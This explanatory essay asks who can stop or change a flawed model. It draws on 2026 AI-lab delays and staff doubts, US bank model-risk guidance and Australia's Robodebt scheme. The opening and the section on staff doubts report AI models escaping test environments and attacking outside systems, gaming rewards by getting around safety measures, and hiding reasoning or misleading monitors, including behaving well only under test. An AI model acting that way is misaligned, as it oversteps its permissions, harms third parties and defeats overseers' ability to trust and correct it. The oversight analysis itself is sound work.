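DT Next reports that Anthropic, like Google and Meta, disclosed that its models had escaped test environments and attacked outside computer systems without its knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' report on the Astra delay, most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved an OpenAI model. These counts don't show which company's models are more prone to such behaviour unless the institute tested both companies' models equally often and in the same way.

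In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic wanted time to protect its models better against theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how well they behave as the company intends. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make models more capable to safety-related work.

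Amodei said that Anthropic delayed its next Claude model to hold itself to a higher standard, not in response to any specific incident. In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) discusses the announcement alongside the year's incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The incidents could have influenced Anthropic's general view of the risk without any one of them causing the delay, but the timing alone can't establish that they did.

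A delay to pretraining affects a model that does not yet exist, so nobody has found a flaw in it. The decision depends on what earlier models suggest about the next one and on whether safety work is keeping pace. A company can more easily act early, before it has spent most of the money, but it is harder to tell when the problem is solved. *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, a UA.News article relaying an Anadolu Agency report, adds that Anthropic may extend the delay if the safety work has not produced good enough results by January. Anthropic will judge those results itself, much as Essex Police decided when their cameras were ready to return.

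It is also uncertain how much Anthropic gave up, since it continued smaller-scale research and kept selling its existing models. Moving more than 100 technical staff is probably better evidence of changed priorities than the six weeks, because those people can't work on the next model's capabilities at the same time.

UA.News reports two further delays. Anthropic postponed the launch of some models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and it held back the full internal deployment of one advanced model for more testing and stronger monitoring. The internal delay addresses a risk that remains when a company withholds a model only from the public. The article does not name the models or give the test results, so it is unclear what Anthropic had learned about them.

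Anthropic also planned to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. Companies increasingly use models to write code and produce training data, so a flaw in one model could affect the next. Two weeks might be enough to notice a common problem. OpenAI recognised sycophancy in GPT-4o within a weekend, but it had the public's reactions to help. A small group of staff could easily miss a fault that appears in one task out of 10,000.

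Companies sometimes withhold a model for reasons other than a flaw. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and said it had no current plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release. Unless there is evidence that Anthropic changed its plans because of a reported flaw, Model 2 should not count as a case where disclosure changed a release decision.

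### Staff who doubt that unreleased models are safe

In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), was based on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

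Mills's report is good evidence of a serious dispute, but much weaker evidence that most staff are on one side of it. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they included people outside the companies, and Mills does not say how many of them personally thought the models unsafe. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a reporter.

One of the sources' two main technical concerns was that models trained by reinforcement learning become better at gaming their rewards, which can include getting around safety measures when this raises their score. The other was that the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. The story does not include the models' names or how often this happened.

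If the concern about misleading explanations is correct, there is less reason to rely on measured evidence. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will get good scores even if it is unsafe, just as a flattering model could do well in an A/B test. The impressions of experienced staff might then be worth more than usual, although a sufficiently deceptive model could mislead the staff too.

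Some employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. The story doesn't describe either company releasing a particular model over such objections, so it doesn't show a company disregarding a disclosure about a model. At the time, staff at both companies were still debating whether to keep future models for internal use, or whether to train them at all.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, citing the delay to pretraining. The point about internal use seems right, given where the year's incidents happened, and it also applies to Anthropic's own heavy use of unreleased models.

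OpenAI's leaders share the unnamed staff's concern. Two days before the Axios report, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he did not specify the first limit or when it should apply. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the proposal. A common limit would reduce the fear of falling behind competitors, which seems to have strongly influenced the earlier decisions about security. Until companies agree on one, each has to decide whether to hold back alone.

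After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar called for the employees to speak directly to the public (IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*). Named testimony would help to show what they had seen, which executives they had told and what those executives had decided. The same article includes a claim by AI commentator Andrew Curran that attitudes among people he knew at the companies began to shift in June because of what they saw in internal tests. That would place the shift before the Hugging Face attack and suggest that staff were responding to the models themselves. But it is one person's impression, and it doesn't show that executives changed their minds at the same time.

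In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators to look for problems its own tests may miss. California sued the company that same week over an alleged culture of putting growth before safety. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, one of the evaluators, Transluce, will examine what is missing from OpenAI's tests of how its models behave after training. A review of that kind in April 2025 might have found that no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI says the evaluators will have deep access to its models and staff, and that their job is to assess and report.

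## Who has the authority to act on a finding

The outside evaluators that OpenAI hired in November 2026 can examine its models and report problems, but OpenAI decides what to do about them. Many people who discover a flaw in a model are in a similar position. They may have any of four powers:

- to see the finding in enough detail to judge it;
- to recommend a response;
- to require a written reply from the people in charge;
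- to stop the model, restrict its use or change its settings.

A person has the authority to act on a finding only if they can stop or change the model. Someone who can only see the finding and recommend a response depends on a manager, who can block the recommendation by not answering it. The model then stays in use, and nobody has to write down why. OpenAI's testers were in roughly this position when they felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update.

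A right to a written reply makes it harder for a manager to do nothing. The manager may still decide badly, but must give a reason that auditors or a court can check later.

A person with the power to stop a model also needs to hear about its flaws and be able to withstand objections. British police chiefs used their power to raise their face-matching threshold, but reversed the decision within weeks when forces complained.

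Adensamer and colleagues point out that staff who use an AI system usually remain responsible for their decisions but have no say in whether or how their organisation uses it. With the Vienna Chamber of Labour, they developed a tool called Vera that helps an employer map who is responsible for what and find the gaps. They argue that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a system's decisions without the skills and knowledge to question them.

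### Effective challenge in American banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to value investments and to work out how much capital they need. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told banks how to manage the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. Bankers usually call this guidance SR 11-7.

Its main principle is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. According to the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), this depends on three things:

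- **Incentives.** Reviewers should generally not have built the model or have a stake in its approval, and their pay should reflect the quality of their reviews.
- **Competence.** They need the technical skill to test the model and should know the business that uses it.
- **Influence.** They need explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers.

Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default, and 5% do. A validator, who tests the bank's models, discovers the gap. Under the 2011 guidance, the validator should have explicit authority to challenge the model's developers and take the finding to more senior staff. Risk-control staff tell the managers concerned, give them a plan for correcting the model, and can restrict its use in the meantime, perhaps to small loans. The business unit that owns the model has it repaired, and someone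 independent reviews the repair. Internal auditors check that these steps are followed and report to the board.

The validator in this example can see the finding and recommend a response, while the risk-control staff can restrict the model. The validator therefore needs a reliable way to reach someone who can stop the model, but doesn't need that power. Validators should report to someone with enough influence to make sure the bank deals with problems promptly.

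If validators find a serious flaw before a bank first uses a model, the bank should wait until the flaw is fixed or use the model only under very tight constraints. It should reject a model that it cannot fix. For models already in use, the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), mentions adjusting the model's output and relying on other models, as well as restricting use. Control staff can grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation procedures, subject to controls such as deadlines and limits on use.

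The regulators advised banks not to rely on users to challenge a model, because users are less likely to object to errors that benefit them. The police forces' complaints fit this pattern, since they were about lost matches rather than false ones.

Banks should also study overrides. If staff often overrule a model, or if their overrides consistently improve on its results, the model probably needs revision. Under such a rule, the call workers' overrides in Allegheny County might have led someone to the fault in the risk scores.

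### Does it work?

The evidence that effective challenge leads to better decisions is thin. Regulators based their guidance on supervisory experience and comments from banks, and cite no comparison between banks that followed it and banks that did not. RMA, an association for bank risk managers, surveyed 100 senior risk leaders, mostly at North American banks. Their banks had an average of 175 quantitative models in their inventories, and cost was the main obstacle to expanding validation. The survey is good evidence that banks keep lists of their models and spend money on testing them, but it doesn't show how often a validator's finding led a bank to restrict a model or whether the restriction prevented a loss.

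The 2011 guidance contains a sensible test of influence, which is whether validation has repeatedly led the bank to change its models or how it uses them. Each year, a bank could record how many serious findings it had, how many led to a restriction, and how long each repair took. These figures could mislead, because a bank with excellent developers might have few models to change, and validators could raise their score by demanding trivial changes. But they would still be better evidence than an organisation chart, which shows only who is supposed to have influence.

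### The 2026 replacement

Regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of effective challenge by people with the expertise, independence and standing to bring about changes, but it is less definite than SR 11-7 about what should follow from a finding.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Validators find a serious flaw | Do not use the model, or use it under very tight constraints, until someone resolves the flaw | Validation clarifies whether corrective action may be warranted |
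| Power to restrict models | Control staff should have it | No such statement in the section on governance |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model and its use |

The new guidance also has less force. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with the guidance. Regulators can still act if a bank manages its models so poorly that it breaks the law or follows unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

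Regulators had a reasonable argument for loosening the wording. A practice that suits one bank may not suit another with different risks, and a full annual review of a minor model could take validators away from an important one. But validators may have owed some of their influence to examiners, and they could now lose it. A validator who could once warn that an examiner would criticise the bank now has to persuade managers on the merits. If banks keep restricting flawed models as often as before, validators' influence probably came from inside the banks.

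The new guidance advises banks on validating traditional credit models, but it does not yet cover generative AI, such as chatbots that advise customers, or AI agents. Regulators called generative AI and agents novel and rapidly evolving, and left banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. They plan to ask for information about how banks use AI.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented case in which people knew about a flaw for years but the government carried on. The scheme calculated welfare debts with a fixed rule, not machine learning. The Department of Human Services (DHS) developed and ran it, with advice from the Department of Social Services (DSS).

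People on benefits reported their earnings to DHS every fortnight. The scheme took a person's annual pay from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the person's reported earnings. If the average was higher, DHS asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported their income. If they could not, DHS demanded repayment.

Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. Her annual pay of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight, so the scheme counts $500 of unreported income in each fortnight she claimed. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned, she gets a demand for $3,250 that she does not owe.

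The calculation was right only for people who earned the same amount every fortnight, which anyone could work out without testing the system. In a 2021 judgment, Justice Murphy of the Federal Court said it should have been obvious to the senior public servants and ministers responsible that many people on benefits do not have a stable income.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023 and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Anti-Corruption Commission's report, summarises the inquiry's findings about them and reaches its own conclusions. It finds that two officials engaged in corrupt conduct and clears the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister.

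### Who knew, and whom they told

Some DHS staff had doubts from the start. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director, objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with "policy, legal or external stakeholders". Jason Ryman, a director, shared her reservations but felt time pressure to advance it.

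Australia's Department of Social Services (DSS) asked its own lawyers about the robodebt plan. In November 2014 they advised that income averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reports that DSS did not pass this advice on, and JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) notes that the lawyers never finalised it.

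DHS knew of the legal problem by early 2015. In February it sent Morrison a brief asking for authority to develop the scheme. The Royal Commission found that DHS recognised in the brief that averaging was inconsistent with policy, would require a change in the law, and was likely to misstate people's fortnightly income. The brief also linked averaging to 866,857 planned checks and savings of about $1 billion. Morrison approved the request.

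Mark Withnell, the DHS manager responsible for the integrity of payments, then told two DSS officials that the scheme would not involve averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he knew averaging would be central to it and had deliberately misled them. The proposal sent to the cabinet's spending committee mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. The committee approved it in March 2015.

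By the end of 2016 the public was criticising the scheme heavily, and in January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry. DSS officials met the Ombudsman's staff that month and did not mention the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman asked for legal advice in February, DSS sent the 2014 advice along with new advice that supported the scheme. The Royal Commission found that the new advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

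DSS also claimed that the 2014 advice was about a different proposal. It withheld the lawyers' original instructions, which would have shown that the claim was false. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The anti-corruption investigators later found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. They cleared her colleague Catherine Halbert, whom the Royal Commission had also accused of misleading the inquiry.

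DHS had meanwhile hired the consultancy PwC to help with the scheme's operational problems. According to the Royal Commission, PwC had nearly finished its report when Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, told a PwC employee not to provide it, and DHS paid the rest of the fee anyway. The anti-corruption investigators cleared Campbell of corrupt conduct, and the documents they obtained from PwC recorded no such instruction. It is therefore uncertain why DHS never received the report.

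Lawyers had further chances to object. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes how the DSS legal team sought advice in September 2017 that would justify averaging. Paul Menzies-McVey, a former DSS chief counsel, testified that he had known of three pieces of adverse legal advice, the earliest from 2014. JURIST's *Australia royal commission* (2023) reports that he did not raise them because he believed they were "no longer of significance".

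The scheme continued until September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. By then, SBS reports, the scheme had recovered more than $750 million from nearly 400,000 people. The government later cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and promised to repay the money.

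### Why the scheme continued

Dishonesty partly explains why no one fixed or stopped the scheme sooner. If Withnell had told DSS the truth, DSS might have insisted on new legislation, and if Wilson had told the Ombudsman the truth, the scheme might have ended in 2017. But two people's lies can't explain why so many others who had doubts did so little.

Authority over the scheme was also badly divided. The DSS lawyers could see the problem and advise their own department, but could not make anyone respond. The Ombudsman could ask questions and publish conclusions, but relied on the departments for the facts. Ministers could have stopped the scheme, but the proposal put to the cabinet committee left out the reason to stop it.

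How much ministers knew is still disputed. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had received a warning in the February brief and did nothing to ensure that the departments prepared the legal changes. The National Anti-Corruption Commission answered that the scheme was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission and that he had to rely on his department. It thought he was unlikely to have noticed the difference between the brief and the later proposal.

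This is a fair answer to the charge of dishonesty, but it is less reassuring about the process. If a competent minister cannot be expected to notice that a legal warning has disappeared within six weeks, someone else must be responsible for noticing. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, assigns much of the responsibility to public servants, whose failure to warn ministers allowed those ministers to maintain that the scheme was lawful.

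The anti-corruption investigators blamed an unrealistic timetable, pressure from a senior DHS official to deliver the savings, and the compliance staff's "profound ignorance" of social security law. Those staff had also failed to involve their department's lawyers properly. Murphy, who approved the settlement of a class action over the scheme, saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful. He suggested that a "stuff-up" was usually a more likely explanation than a conspiracy.

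### Making silence harder

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would give more power to people who find a flaw. Officials who receive draft legal advice would have three months to have it finalised or record why they had decided against it, which is close to giving the lawyers who wrote it a right to a written reply. Under such a rule, DSS could not have left the 2014 advice in draft without recording a reason.

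The written reply that DSS gave the Ombudsman in 2017 was misleading, so the Royal Commission also recommended that public servants have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, that the Ombudsman have stronger powers to obtain information, and that each department's legal division supervise its replies. Supervision might not have helped in 2017, given the state of the departments' legal teams, but access to the lawyers' original instructions would have exposed the false claim.

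Under other recommendations, each budget proposal that ministers see should state whether it needs a change in the law, and officials should attach any legal advice on that question. According to the anti-corruption investigators, by February 2026 the government had implemented these recommendations, those about the Ombudsman, and most of those about government lawyers.

The investigators described a stronger safeguard: requiring a favourable opinion from an independent lawyer before a proposal of this kind could reach the cabinet committee. They did not formally recommend it because they thought the Royal Commission's changes were sufficient. But the Commission's rule that officials must attach any legal advice they have still lets a department avoid asking for advice if it fears the answer. Requiring a favourable opinion would force officials to ask, and an unfavourable opinion would automatically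 stop the proposal.

### AI companies and outside regulators

At AI companies, the executives who want to launch a model usually also have the power to stop it. The OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring of internal tests got a reply from executives but couldn't make the company slow down. They seem to have had the competence that effective challenge requires, but not the influence. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that its internal testers have more influence than they did in 2025, although one decision is not yet the pattern the bank regulators had in mind.

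Companies can limit their executives' discretion by setting thresholds in advance, such as the "critical" level that led OpenAI to slow the launch of GPT-6 Astra. The level gave staff a more definite reason to cite than their own unease. But OpenAI can rewrite the framework that sets the level, and a threshold protects the public less if the people it restrains can change it.

An outside body can reduce this conflict of interest, depending on its powers. The Royal Commission asked the Australian government to consider a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions, but did not propose giving it the power to halt them. By contrast, under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and it can fine a company that does not comply.

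A regulator with the power to stop a model still needs good information to use that power well. Outsiders know less about a model than its developer does, so a regulator could be misled much as the Ombudsman was. A regulator that can inspect test results and internal messages is in a better position than one that must rely on the company's summary.

### Fixed rules or case-by-case decisions

Some findings are false alarms, and a rule that stops a model after every report would do harm each time the alarm was false. Suppose an organisation receives 100 reports of serious flaws. Ignoring a real flaw does 50 units of harm, and stopping the model does 5 units whether or not the flaw is real. The table compares four ways of responding.

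| Response | Total cost if 20 flaws are real | Total cost if 5 are real |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model every time | 500 | 500 |
| Careful manager (stops for 80% of real flaws and 25% of false alarms) | 380 | 189 |
| Manager under pressure to continue (30% and 5%) | 750 | 206 |
| Never stop | 1,000 | 250 |

A careful manager does better than an automatic rule in both columns. A manager under pressure also does better than the rule if false alarms are very common, but does much worse if one report in five is real. The case for a fixed rule therefore depends on how reliable the reports are and how far the organisation can trust the person who would otherwise decide.

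Discretion also helps with new kinds of flaw, because a rule can cover only the problems its writers thought of. A rule that blocked models with bad test scores would have let the sycophantic GPT-4o update through, and only someone with the discretion to act on the testers' unease could have stopped it.

Fixed rules are most useful when a delay would hurt the person deciding but the flaw would hurt other people. DHS officials had a budget deadline and a savings target, while people on benefits received the false debts. A rule is also easier to agree on before anyone knows which project it will stop, because once a project has a launch date and a budget, someone will oppose any delay.

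An organisation can take a middle course by making a pause automatic after a serious finding and letting a named person lift it by giving written reasons. A manager who is confident that a report is a false alarm can then end the pause quickly, so a needless pause does less harm than the table suggests. If nobody responds to the report, the model stays off. The 2011 bank guidance was somewhat similar, in that banks were not supposed to use a seriously flawed model until someone had resolved the problem, except under very tight constraints.

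The reasons for continuing also have to reach someone who can challenge them. If the only person who reads them is the manager who wants to continue, having to give reasons won't restrain that manager much. In a bank, the challenger could be an internal auditor who reports to the board. In government, it could be the Ombudsman, provided officials hand over the evidence as well as their account of it.
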